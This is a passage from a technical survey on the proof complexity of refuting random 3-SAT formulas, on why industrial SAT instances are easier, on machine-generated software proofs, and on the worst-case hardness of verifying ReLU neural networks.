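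Beame and colleagues ruled out a sudden drop. They proved that a random 3-SAT formula of density Δ almost certainly has no resolution refutation smaller than

2^(Ω(n/Δ^(4+ε))),

where ε is any small positive number and Ω hides a constant factor. They also gave a procedure that finds a refutation in time 2^(O(n/Δ)). The exponent shrinks as a power of the density, which they described as "a slow and gradual decline in complexity".

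Their procedure tries every assignment to the first t = 5n/Δ variables. Each assignment makes one literal false in many of the clauses, leaving about seven two-literal clauses for every remaining variable. Random 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at density 1, so these clauses are almost certainly contradictory, and a 2-SAT algorithm quickly proves it. This takes roughly 2ᵗ steps. For 10,000 variables, t is 500 at density 100 and still 50 at density 1,000. The time becomes polynomial only at about n²/log n clauses.

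Running time can appear to drop sharply on a graph even when the exponent declines slowly. If the running time is 2^(cn/Δ) for some constant c, doubling the density Δ reduces the time to its square root, so a search of a million steps takes only a thousand. But at any fixed density, the time still grows exponentially with n. The description "easy again" therefore fits the formulas of 20 to 50 variables in the early experiments better than it fits large ones.

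### Refutation with eigenvalues

Spectral refutation avoids the limits of resolution by using statistics of the whole formula. For 3-SAT it has two stages, and *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas* (Feige, Kim and Ofek, 2006) describes the first in detail. This stage builds an n × n matrix that records how often each pair of variables occurs together with the same sign and how often with opposite signs. The matrix's largest eigenvalue gives an upper bound on the number of clauses in which any assignment can make exactly one or two literals true. In a sufficiently dense random formula, this bound is barely more than three-quarters of the clauses, so a satisfying assignment would have to make all three literals true in nearly a quarter of the clauses or more.

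A second limit is that no assignment can make much more than half of the literals true, because each variable occurs about as often with a negation as without one. A formula with m clauses has 3m literals, so at most about 3m/2 can be true. A quarter of the clauses have three true literals each, which accounts for 3m/4 of these. The other 3m/4 clauses need at least one each, and only about 3m/4 true literals remain, so nearly all of these clauses have exactly one. Nearly every clause in the formula therefore has one or three true literals, so an assignment that satisfies the 3-SAT formula would also have to satisfy nearly all the clauses as XOR constraints, which require an odd number of true literals.

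The second stage shows that no assignment can do this. Gaussian elimination can prove that the constraints don't all hold, but not that many of them must fail. This stage instead takes pairs of XOR constraints that share a variable and adds each pair modulo 2. The shared variable cancels, leaving a constraint on four variables. With m constraints on n variables, there are about m²/n such pairs, up to a constant factor, and each gives one new constraint. These go into a larger matrix with a row for every pair of variables, or about n² rows. Its largest eigenvalue is informative once there is roughly one constraint per row. That happens when m²/n reaches n², which means m is about n^1.5.

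With 10,000 variables, the satisfiability threshold lies near 42,670 clauses. Ignoring constants, efficient refutation begins near 10,000^1.5, or 1,000,000 clauses, about 23 times as many. Between these two numbers, almost every formula is unsatisfiable, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can prove this for most of the formulas. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of variables, so for a million variables it is about 234.

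How easy a formula is to refute depends on which clauses it contains as well as how many. When a random 3CNF formula has c·n^1.5 clauses, for large enough c, Feige and Ofek (2007), in *Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas*, extract a subformula with only about c²n clauses, up to a constant, and refute it by spectral methods. The subformula has a constant number of clauses per variable, and nobody knows how to refute a random formula of that density efficiently. The algorithm succeeds because it can choose clauses that fit together in a way that makes refutation easier.

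### Short certificates that are hard to find

Feige, Kim and Ofek found that short refutations exist at somewhat lower densities than fast algorithms for finding them. They start with the same first stage, which implies that a satisfying assignment can break the XOR version of only about n√Δ clauses. Then they look for small groups of clauses that can't all hold as XOR constraints. The clauses (a ∨ b ∨ c) and (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) form such a group, because the first needs an odd number of true variables among a, b and c while the second needs an even number. More generally, a group is inconsistent if every variable occurs in it an even number of times and the total number of negations is odd, because adding up its constraints then gives 0 = 1.

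Every inconsistent group contains at least one clause that fails as an XOR constraint. If a formula has more non-overlapping inconsistent groups than the failures a satisfying assignment allows, it is unsatisfiable.

A rough count shows when there are enough inconsistent groups. Groups of k clauses that are inconsistent become plentiful once kΔ² exceeds n, so k has to be about n/Δ². The formula then has room for m/k, or about Δ³, groups without overlap. This number exceeds n√Δ once Δ is greater than n^0.4, which happens at about n^1.4 clauses. For 10,000 variables, this means about 398,000 clauses and 63,000 groups of about six clauses each. The full proof allows limited overlap between groups, because a large collection of separate groups is hard both to prove possible and to find.

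Checking such a certificate takes polynomial time, because it only requires computing the eigenvalue, counting the signs and going through the groups. Finding the groups is harder. Feige and colleagues give a method that takes time 2^(O(n^0.2 log n)), and they leave open whether a polynomial-time method exists. Formulas with 10,000 variables and between about 398,000 and 1,000,000 clauses therefore have short refutations that no known algorithm finds efficiently. The neural certificates proposed in Britain's Safeguarded AI programme similarly rely on being easier to check than to find.

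Certificates of this kind may exist at much lower densities. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) uses non-rigorous methods from physics to estimate that these certificates appear in large formulas at any constant density above 19, which means more than 190,000 clauses for 10,000 variables.

### Trading time for clauses

Running time does not change abruptly at n^1.5 clauses either. Raghavendra and colleagues extended spectral refutation to sparser formulas by using larger matrices. For any δ between 0 and 1, their algorithm refutes random 3-SAT formulas with about n^(1.5 − δ/2) clauses in time exp(n^δ), ignoring logarithmic factors in both. If Δ is the number of clauses per variable, the exponent is n/Δ². The exponent for Beame and colleagues' procedure is n/Δ, so adding clauses speeds it up much less.

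The following values are for 10,000 variables and ignore constants and logarithmic factors. They indicate how the two methods scale but do not predict running times.

| Clauses | Density Δ | n/Δ (Davis–Putnam style) | n/Δ² (spectral) | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,670 | 4.27 | 2,340 | 550 | Formulas become unsatisfiable |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | No efficient refutation known |
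| 398,000 | 40 | 250 | 6 | Short certificates provably exist |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 | Spectral refutation becomes efficient |
| 10,900,000 | 1,090 | 9 | below 1 | Resolution proofs become short |

### Sum-of-squares lower bounds

Sum of squares is a more powerful proof system that includes these spectral methods. It represents true and false as 1 and −1 and proves inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares, which are never negative. Suppose that x, y and z must all differ from one another, although each can only be 1 or −1. Then xy + yz + zx would have to equal −3. But

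(x + y + z)² = 3 + 2(xy + yz + zx),

and since the left-hand side is at least 0, the sum of products is at least −1.5. The three variables therefore can't all differ. This proof has degree 2, the highest power it uses. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method, can search for proofs of degree d in time n^(O(d)).

In *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP*, Kothari, Mori and colleagues (2017) proved that a sum-of-squares proof that a random 3-SAT instance is unsatisfiable must have degree at least about n/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of variables and Δ is the number of clauses per variable. This matches the algorithm of Raghavendra and colleagues. With 10,000 variables and 100,000 clauses, the degree must be on the order of 100. Proofs of constant degree, which a computer can find in polynomial time, require about n^1.5 clauses. Combined with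 a theorem of Lee, Raghavendra and Steurer, the result extends this limit to every other semidefinite relaxation of polynomial size.

The obstacle is again parity. Suppose we set the three literals of a clause by choosing at random among the four patterns with an odd number of true literals. Every pattern satisfies the clause, yet any two of the literals behave like independent coin tosses. Because a random formula also has strong expansion, these local choices are consistent with each other over any small part of it. Kothari and colleagues used them to assign an "average value" to every low-degree polynomial, as a real distribution over satisfying assignments would. The formula has no satisfying assignment, but a low-degree proof can't establish this.

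They also showed that a weaker guarantee can be far easier to prove. In 1-in-3-SAT, exactly one literal of each clause must be true. At high enough constant density, no assignment satisfies much more than 3/8 of the constraints of a random instance. With n variables and only slightly more than n constraints, a constant-degree proof shows that no assignment satisfies much more than 3/4 of them. Improving on 3/4 with n^1.2 constraints requires a degree of about n^0.6, at which point the provable bound drops straight to about 3/8. For 10,000 variables and 63,000 constraints, that degree is about 250.

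### Theorems about proof systems and conjectures about algorithms

The lower bounds for resolution and sum of squares are unconditional theorems, but each applies to only one proof method. For example, Grigoriev proved that sum of squares needs degree proportional to n to refute unsatisfiable XOR systems with good expansion, although Gaussian elimination refutes them quickly.

Researchers have proved similar bounds for several other systems. In August 2026, Carenini's *Random 3-CNF Formulas Are Hard for k-DNF Resolution* extended them to a stronger form of resolution, whose lines can join small "and" expressions with "or". Almost every random 3-SAT formula needs proofs of more than 2^(n^δ) lines in this system, for some δ > 0, at every constant density above the first-moment bound of 5.19. This holds for "and" expressions of up to about √(log n) literals. Sofronova and Sokolov list no lower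 bound for systems that can reason by counting. One such system, TC⁰-Frege, has short refutations for formulas with more than n^1.4 clauses, where Feige, Kim and Ofek's certificates exist.

Statements about all algorithms remain conjectures. Feige hypothesized in 2002 that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify, for most random 3-SAT formulas of large constant density, that every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses. Proving this hypothesis would also prove that P differs from NP. A related conjecture, which *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) restates for XOR constraints, is that polynomial-time algorithms need about n^(k/2) constraints to produce certificates of this kind, or n^1.5 when k is 3.

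Both conjectures allow short certificates to exist if they are hard to find. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that, for any power of n, there is a clause length k at which random k-SAT formulas with that many clauses resist even Arthur–Merlin proofs. In these proofs, an all-powerful prover answers a randomised checker. If the assumption is right, most of these formulas have no short certificate of any kind.

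The algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis runs in subexponential time for clauses of any fixed length, as Dias and Lima explain in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026). This disproves the strong assumption, made in some work, that refuting random 4-SAT takes time exponential in n. It does not contradict the resolution lower bounds or Feige's hypothesis.

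A quantum version of Feige's hypothesis is false. In quantum 3-SAT, each constraint restricts the joint state of three quantum bits. *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026) gives an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm that refutes random instances at a large enough constant density. The parity obstacle exists in the quantum problem too, but the algorithm can overcome it because quantum constraints don't commute, meaning the order of applying them matters. Classical constraints do commute, so the method doesn't work for ordinary 3-SAT, where the best known polynomial-time algorithms still need n^1.5 clauses to refute random instances.

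Other recent work relaxes the assumption that formulas are fully random. Spectral refutation still works above n^(k/2) constraints, up to logarithmic factors, when we take any formula and flip the sign of each literal with a small probability (the smoothed setting). *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026) obtains comparable results when only the choice of variables is random.

The lower bounds don't strictly need randomness. The width argument applies to any unsatisfiable formula with boundary expansion, and Kothari and colleagues' theorem covers any suitable set of constraints that has no small, unusually dense parts. But the only examples they knew of that met this condition were random.

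## Do formulas from real engineering behave like random ones?

SAT solvers are routine tools in chip design and software testing. They easily solve industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses, as Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) noted in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*. Yet a random 3-SAT formula near the threshold can be too hard for the same solvers when it has only several hundred variables.

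Industrial formulas usually describe something that people designed. In bounded model checking, for example, an engineer asks whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state within T steps. The formula has one variable for each signal at each step, and its clauses describe how the signals at one step determine those at the next. A satisfying assignment is a run of the circuit that ends in the forbidden state. Each clause links signals that are close together in the circuit and in time, whereas a clause in a random formula may link any three variables.

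Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, so if they quickly find an industrial formula unsatisfiable, it must have a short resolution refutation. Large random formulas near the threshold lack such refutations. Researchers have looked for over 25 years for a measurable property that separates the two kinds of formula. Li and colleagues wrote that nobody had found one that both predicts running time well and can be used to prove that formulas with the property are easy.

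### Communities of variables

The most studied candidate is community structure. To measure it, researchers draw a graph with a node for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. A community is a group of variables with many lines between them and few to variables outside the group. The modularity score of a division into communities is the share of lines that fall inside communities minus the share expected if the lines were placed at random, with each variable keeping its number of lines. The modularity of a formula is the score of its best division, and it can't exceed 1.

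Ansótegui, Giráldez-Cru and Levy found in 2012 that industrial formulas have much higher modularity than random ones. Two years later, Newsham and colleagues found that formulas with higher modularity tended to take less time to solve, a correlation Li and colleagues call "good-to-strong".

An extreme case shows why communities might help. A formula made of 1,000 separate blocks of three variables each has a modularity of 0.999. A solver can handle each block separately by trying eight assignments, so it needs 8,000 checks rather than one for each of the formula's 2³⁰⁰⁰ assignments.

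But a formula with high modularity can still be hard if its communities are hard. In *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016), Mull, Fremont and Seshia constructed highly modular formulas that need exponentially long refutations. A simple example is a formula made of 100 separate blocks, each a random 3-SAT formula with n/100 variables and a density above the threshold. Its modularity is about 0.99. A resolution step needs two clauses that share a variable, so no step can combine clauses from different blocks. A refutation therefore has to refute a single block, which takes a number of clauses exponential in n/100.

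The clauses that connect communities can also make a formula hard. Suppose we choose one variable from each of many large communities and add a hard random formula on those variables. The added clauses are too few to change modularity much, so a highly modular formula can have any level of difficulty. The correlation between modularity and running time must therefore depend on other properties that industrial formulas share.

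### Backdoors and frequent variables

Williams, Gomes and Selman proposed a different explanation in 2003, based on what they called backdoors. A backdoor is a set of variables whose values, once fixed, leave a formula that a simple, fast procedure can settle. If a formula with a million variables has a backdoor of 20, trying every combination of values for those 20 takes about a million quick checks.

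Random formulas seem to have only large backdoors. Beame and colleagues' refutation procedure starts by setting variables that form a backdoor, since a 2-SAT algorithm can settle the rest. For a formula with 10,000 variables at density 100, this backdoor contains 500 variables, which gives 2⁵⁰⁰ cases.

A small backdoor helps only a solver that finds it. A formula with a million variables has about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of 20 variables, so the solver can't try them all and has to rely on its rules for choosing variables. This may be why backdoor size predicts running time poorly. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which the two did not correlate strongly for clause-learning solvers, and they point out that the same industrial formula can have both small and large backdoors.

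Variable frequencies also differ. In a uniformly random formula, most variables occur about equally often. Ansótegui, Bonet and Levy found in 2009 that the frequencies in industrial formulas follow a power law, meaning that the number of variables that occur d times is roughly proportional to d^(−β) for some constant β. Most variables occur in a handful of clauses, but a few occur in a great many. A solver that branches on the frequent variables first can simplify many clauses at once, so this unevenness might make formulas easier to solve.

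### Communities within communities

Li and colleagues tried to fix the shortcomings of community structure as a measure by applying it repeatedly. Their method divides the graph into communities to maximise modularity, divides each community in the same way, and stops when no further division increases modularity. The result is a tree whose leaves are small groups of variables. People tend to build large systems from modules that contain smaller modules, and the researchers expected formulas describing such systems to have the same hierarchy.

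They tested the idea on 10,869 formulas of five kinds. Some came from the verification, cryptography, crafted, random and "agile" tracks of the 2016 to 2018 SAT competitions, and they generated others themselves. They measured 49 properties of each formula and ran a clause-learning solver called MapleSAT on it for up to 5,000 seconds. A statistical model could identify each formula's kind from the 49 properties with over 99% accuracy.

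A second model predicted the logarithm of the solving time and accounted for about 83% of its variation. The share was 94% for the agile track, 85% for crafted formulas, 81% for random ones, 74% for verification and only 48% for cryptography. Before fitting this model, the researchers removed the formulas that MapleSAT solved almost immediately and those it failed to solve in 5,000 seconds, leaving 1,880. The results therefore show how well the model separates fast from slow among formulas the solver can finish. They don't show how well it would predict which formulas the solver can't finish, which matters more for verification.

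The cryptographic formulas are a problem for any theory that says formulas are easy because they come from engineering. Solving some of them means finding an input that produces a given output of SHA-1 or SHA-256, two standard functions for computing a short fingerprint of a file. Engineers designed these functions, and their circuits repeat the same few operations in every round, but the designers wanted this problem to be hard. Li and colleagues write that their experiments and earlier ones leave it unclear why solvers struggle with cryptographic formulas.

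At the top level of the tree, the number of lines between communities grew in proportion to the number of variables in random formulas, but more slowly than that in verification formulas. This is what one would expect if random formulas are expanders, graphs in which every group of nodes has many lines leading out of it, and verification formulas are not. The usual argument that a formula's resolution refutations must be long relies on expansion, so it does not apply to a formula without large expanding parts.

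Li and colleagues proved part of this connection, showing that the graph contains no large expander if the tree is shallow and every large community has few enough lines between its parts. They could not prove that such formulas have short refutations. They also hid a small, sparse expander inside the hierarchy to construct formulas that have favourable values for several of their measures but still need refutations longer than any polynomial.

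In a separate experiment, they generated formulas with a chosen hierarchy. Increasing the size of the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000. Adding a fifth level to a four-level hierarchy raised it from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000. Larger communities and deeper hierarchies also mean more variables, so part of the increase may reflect size, although the jumps look like thresholds. The generator also makes all the smallest communities the same size, which is not true of industrial formulas.

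### Random formulas with realistic features

One can also find out which features matter by building them into random formulas one at a time. Uneven variable frequencies and locality can both lower the 3-SAT threshold a long way, but neither can raise it above 5.191. This limit is the first-moment bound, which depends only on a fixed assignment satisfying each clause with probability 7/8. That probability is the same however one chooses the variables, provided that each clause has three different variables with random signs.

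Take power-law frequencies first. With n variables and exponent β, the most frequent variables occur about n^(1/(β−1)) times each. If the number of clauses is proportional to n, the number that contain all of the three most frequent variables is of order

n^(3/(β−1) − 2).

This number grows with n when β is below 2.5. For β = 2.25 and a million variables, it is about 250, ignoring constants. Those 250 clauses almost certainly include all eight sign combinations of their three variables, a contradiction that resolution refutes in 15 clauses. Large formulas with β below 2.5 are therefore almost always unsatisfiable and easy to refute at any constant density. Above 2.5, this contradiction becomes rare. Bläsius, Friedrich and colleagues proved in 2021 that some random formulas with uneven frequencies need resolution refutations longer than any polynomial, so unevenness alone doesn't make formulas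 easy.

Locality has a stronger effect. In the earlier example of separate three-variable blocks, giving each block nine random clauses makes the density 3. A block is unsatisfiable only if its nine clauses include all eight sign combinations, which happens with probability 1.08%. The whole formula is satisfiable only if every block is, and the probability of this is about 34% with 300 variables and about 0.002% with 3,000. An ordinary random 3-SAT formula with 3,000 variables and the same density is almost certainly satisfiable.

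The blocks in this example don't overlap, which makes it cruder than any industrial formula. But the same reasoning applies whenever a formula has many small regions, each with some fixed probability of containing a contradiction. Bläsius and colleagues modelled locality by placing variables and clauses in a geometric space and making clauses more likely to contain nearby variables. They found that the resulting formulas contain small unsatisfiable parts that an algorithm can find in polynomial time. In such formulas the switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable need not coincide with a peak in difficulty, because the contradiction that makes the formula unsatisfiable also makes it easy to refute.

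### Clause density and the choice of encoding

For random 3-SAT formulas of a given size, clause density predicts fairly well how long a solver will take, but it is less informative for industrial formulas. Density was among the five most useful properties in both of Li and colleagues' models, partly because they generated their random 3-SAT and 5-SAT formulas exactly at the two thresholds. An unusual density could therefore help to identify a formula as random and so slow to solve. They conclude that density alone can't explain difficulty except in extreme cases, since easy and hard formulas can have the same density. They add that satisfiability thresholds are "poorly defined for industrial instances".

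In bounded model checking, the density of a formula doesn't determine whether it is satisfiable. If one step of a circuit contributes v variables and c clauses, then T steps contribute about Tv variables and Tc clauses, so the density is about c/v for every T. Suppose that a counter in the circuit first triggers an error at step 1,000. The formula is unsatisfiable when T is 999 and satisfiable when T is 1,000, although the density is practically the same. The answer depends on the number of steps, and an engineer who knew the critical number would already have found the bug.

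Density also depends on how one translates a problem into clauses. For example, the problem might be to colour a graph of 1,000 nodes and 2,000 lines with three colours. One translation gives each node a variable for each colour. One clause per node requires it to have at least one colour, and three clauses per line stop its two ends from sharing a colour. Three more clauses per node can stop it from having two colours at once, but these are optional because a node with two permitted colours can drop one. Another translation writes each node's colour as a two-digit binary number and rules out the unused fourth value.

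| Translation | Variables | Clauses | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable per colour | 3,000 | 7,000 | 2.33 |
| The same, with two colours at once forbidden | 3,000 | 10,000 | 3.33 |
| Binary colour numbers | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.50 |

The graph and the answer are the same in each row. The graph has 2 lines per node, whichever translation is used. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor used a measure of this kind, the graph's average connectivity, in their colouring experiments.

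The effect can be much larger. Many proofs and some programs need clauses of exactly three literals, and one can split a longer clause by introducing new variables:

(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) becomes (a ∨ b ∨ x) ∧ (¬x ∨ c ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ d ∨ e).

If a, b, c, d and e are all false, the first new clause forces x to be true, the second forces y to be true, and the third fails. If any of the five is true, some values of x and y satisfy all three clauses. A random 5-SAT formula at its predicted threshold has about 21.1 clauses per variable. Converting it this way produces about 63.4 clauses and 43.2 variables for each original variable, a density of 1.47. That is far inside the easy region for random 3-SAT, where almost every formula is satisfiable. But the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, and the original is at its threshold.

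Solvers usually make the opposite change before searching. They eliminate variables by combining the clauses that contain them, and eliminating x and y here gives back the original clause. Li and colleagues applied such a preprocessor to all their formulas, so any density measured after that step depends partly on the software.

A density threshold therefore requires a fixed encoding as well as a rule for generating instances. Industrial formulas come from different sources and use different encodings, so they could not all lie on a single curve.

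### Proofs about programs

Program verification is the nearest thing to a large-scale test of whether worst-case hardness matters for designed systems. It is harder than SAT in general, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Termination is one of the six properties that the annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) checks for C programs, and others include memory safety and the absence of arithmetic overflow. Beyer and Strejček report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that the 2026 competition ran 61 verifiers for C on a set of 36,402 tasks.

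A verifier can support its verdict that a program is correct with a witness, which other tools then check. The witness can contain invariants, which are conditions that hold every time the program reaches a given point. Suppose a loop reads the entries of a list in order. A single proof that the position always lies between the first entry and the last rules out a read beyond the end of the list. That proof covers any number of passes through the loop, whereas bounded model checking needs a new copy of the constraints for each step.

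Even here, proving correctness is less convenient than reporting a bug. For memory safety and data races (conflicts between parts of a program running at the same time), the 2026 competition accepted witnesses of violations but had no format for witnesses of correctness. It also introduced a ranking that counts only proofs of correctness, alongside the existing one for finding bugs.

Anyone can contribute tasks to the competition, so they are not a random sample of software. The organisers are still trying to add more industrial code, and in a single year they increased the number of tasks based on one Intel security module from 146 to 836. The share of tasks that verifiers solve therefore depends on what people submit, and it can change from year to year even if the tools don't.

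The proofs that Anthropic published in October 2026 go further because they concern widely used libraries and the machine code that computers run. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned each test into a theorem that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small trusted core of the Rocq proof assistant checked them. Within a few weeks, the team proved the theorem for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries.

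There are more than 2^(500,000,000) inputs of that size. The proofs are far shorter than a list of cases would be, at about 180 million lines in total (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical figure of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A single average isn't enough to tell how proof length grows with program size, but it does show that a machine can find and check proofs for some programs of this size.

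Part of the success comes from the proof system. Rocq can reason by induction, which resolution can't, so a proof about a loop doesn't have to repeat the same argument for each pass. The structure of the programs also matters, because induction needs some pattern in them.

When Claude found a bug, it could also change the problem by patching the code and proving the property of the corrected program. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some targets remained unproved, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications. The 239 theorems show that many such properties can be proved, but not how often an attempt succeeds. They also hold only for a model of the computer that assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget and a particular behaviour of the Linux operating system.

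The absence of crashes is a modest specification, and proofs of more demanding ones followed within weeks. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging service Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents worked on the unmodified code and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof in the Lean proof assistant. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that have to be trusted. A person who wants to know what the theorems mean can read those lines, which are about 1/250 the length of the proofs.

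Neural networks lack much of what made these proofs possible. In a fully connected network, each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it, so the constraints don't fall into small, loosely linked communities. The network has no loops with invariants that a programmer had in mind, and one can't patch a single faulty line. This doesn't prove that networks are hard to verify, since XORSAT has no communities either and elimination solves it quickly. But networks differ in structure from both industrial and random formulas, so the ease of industrial formulas is weak evidence about networks, as is the hardness of random ones.

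## How hard is neural network verification in the worst case?

Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a ReLU network and a specification that the network violates exactly when the formula has a solution. Verifying networks is therefore at least as hard as solving 3-SAT in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued this in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early complete verifier, and concluded that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. That requires proving that every violation has a short proof, which puts the problem in NP, and that an NP-complete problem translates into it. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the paper's proofs of both and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

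### Short proofs of violations

Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the short proof, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. But they had not ruled out that some networks have violations only at inputs whose values have an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of each ReLU's state, on or off, which takes 1,000 bits for a network with 1,000 ReLUs. With every state fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a violation with those states, if there is one, in polynomial time. It also follows that whenever a violation exists, there is one whose values are reasonably short.

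The same argument gives a polynomial-time verifier for networks with few ReLUs. A network with twenty ReLUs has about a million combinations of ReLU states, however many inputs it has, and the verifier solves one linear program for each combination.

Proving that a network is safe is a coNP problem. A complete verifier must rule out every combination of states that occurs in the input region, individually or in groups, and there may be no short proof that rules them all out.

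### Forcing inputs to be true or false

The other gap concerned the translation from 3-SAT, which represents each variable by an input that should be 0 or 1. A network also accepts 0.2, so the translation needs a way to reject the values in between. Katz and colleagues attached a small circuit to each input x, which computed

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

for a small constant ε. They claimed that for x between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1, however, the input 0.2 gives exactly 0 and passes the test. Every other value between 0 and 1 passes too. Sälzer and Lange replaced the circuit with

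ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues had also repaired this step in a later version of their paper, but not the argument about short proofs.

### How simple a hard network can be

Verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange build a network with 2n + m ReLUs whose inputs range from 0 to 1. Its output is the sum of the inputs' distances from ½, minus a penalty for each clause that fails. The output reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds.

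Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any positive fractions c and d, although their proof for this case uses networks with eight layers.

One might still hope that verification is easy on a small enough input region, such as the tiny neighbourhood in a local robustness specification. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that it is not. They start from a graph with a positive or negative weight w on each line, and ask whether some division of the nodes into two groups makes the weights of the lines between the groups add up to more than zero. This problem is NP-complete. The matching network has one input per node and computes the sum of

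w × |xᵢ − xⱼ|

over all lines, using two ReLUs for each. If the inputs are 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the output is the total weight between the groups. The network has no biases, so halving every input halves the output. A positive output anywhere therefore implies a positive output arbitrarily close to the origin. By shifting the network, one can move this point into any region that has an interior, so verification is coNP-hard on every such region, however small.

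### Four ReLUs per clause

A construction from July 2026 makes the link to satisfiability especially direct, because the network's maximum output counts clauses. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, uses one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The value v of a literal is x if the literal is a variable and 1 − x if it is a negation. For each clause, the network contains four ReLUs:

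- three literal units, one for each literal, which output max(0, v − ½) and enter the final sum with weight 2/3
- one overflow unit, which outputs max(0, A − 1/3), where A is the average of the three literal values, and enters the sum with weight −1

When every input is 0 or 1, what a clause adds to the output depends only on how many of its literals are true.

| True literals | From the literal units | From the overflow unit | Total |
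|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The overflow unit cancels whatever a second or third true literal in a clause would add, so the output is one third of the number of satisfied clauses.

Inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a higher output. Let D be the sum, over the three literals of a clause, of the distance between the literal's value and the nearest whole number. Some algebra shows that the clause contributes

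min(A, 1/3) − D/3.

Now round every input to 0 or 1. If the clause is true after rounding, it then contributes 1/3, and it can't have contributed more than that before. If it is false after rounding, each literal value was at most ½ and so equalled its own distance from the nearest whole number. In that case A = D/3, and the clause contributed at most 0 before rounding and exactly 0 afterwards. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and the maximum over all inputs is

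(m − u)/3,

where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

The formula with all eight clauses on a, b and c gives a network with 32 ReLUs. Every assignment breaks exactly one clause, so the maximum is 7/3. Removing one clause leaves 28 ReLUs and seven clauses that can all be satisfied together, so the maximum is still 7/3 but now reaches m/3. Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas by computing the networks' maxima with a general optimisation program, and the results agreed with the identity to within rounding error.

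### A family of networks with the 3-SAT threshold

Soltanalian's construction implies that some verification problems have exactly the satisfiability threshold of random 3-SAT, although Soltanalian does not draw this conclusion. Suppose we build the network for a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, and specify that its output never exceeds (m − 1)/3. If the formula is satisfiable, the output reaches m/3 and violates the specification. If it is unsatisfiable, every assignment breaks at least one clause, so the specification holds.

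The network has 4m ReLUs and n inputs, so the number of ReLUs per input is four times the clause density. The predicted 3-SAT threshold of 4.267 therefore corresponds to about 17.07 ReLUs per input. Large networks in this family should almost always have a violation below that number and almost never above it. The claim about networks above it is proved, because Achlioptas and Vorobyev showed that the 3-SAT threshold is no higher than predicted. The proved lower bound of 3.52 on the threshold implies that violations almost always exist up to about 14.1 ReLUs per input.

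The family has a control parameter, a rule for generating instances, and a window that narrows as the networks grow. Whether the amount of computation also peaks near 17 depends on the verifier. Interval bounds give an upper bound of m for every formula, so they are useless here. The straight-line relaxation gives a much tighter bound by replacing each literal unit with the line v/2, so that each clause contributes min(A, 1/3). Setting every input to ½ makes this contribution 1/3, so the bound is m/3 for every formula, satisfiable or not. This is always 1/3 above the required (m − 1)/3.

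The verifier then has to split input ranges, and splitting one at ½ amounts to deciding whether its variable is true or false. As long as every clause has either a true literal or two undecided ones, setting the undecided inputs to ½ keeps the relaxed bound at m/3. The bound can start to fall only when some clause has two false literals and no true one, which is also when the Davis–Putnam procedure would force the third literal to be true. Branch and bound with this relaxation would therefore search much as Davis–Putnam does, and its running time would probably peak near the threshold too.

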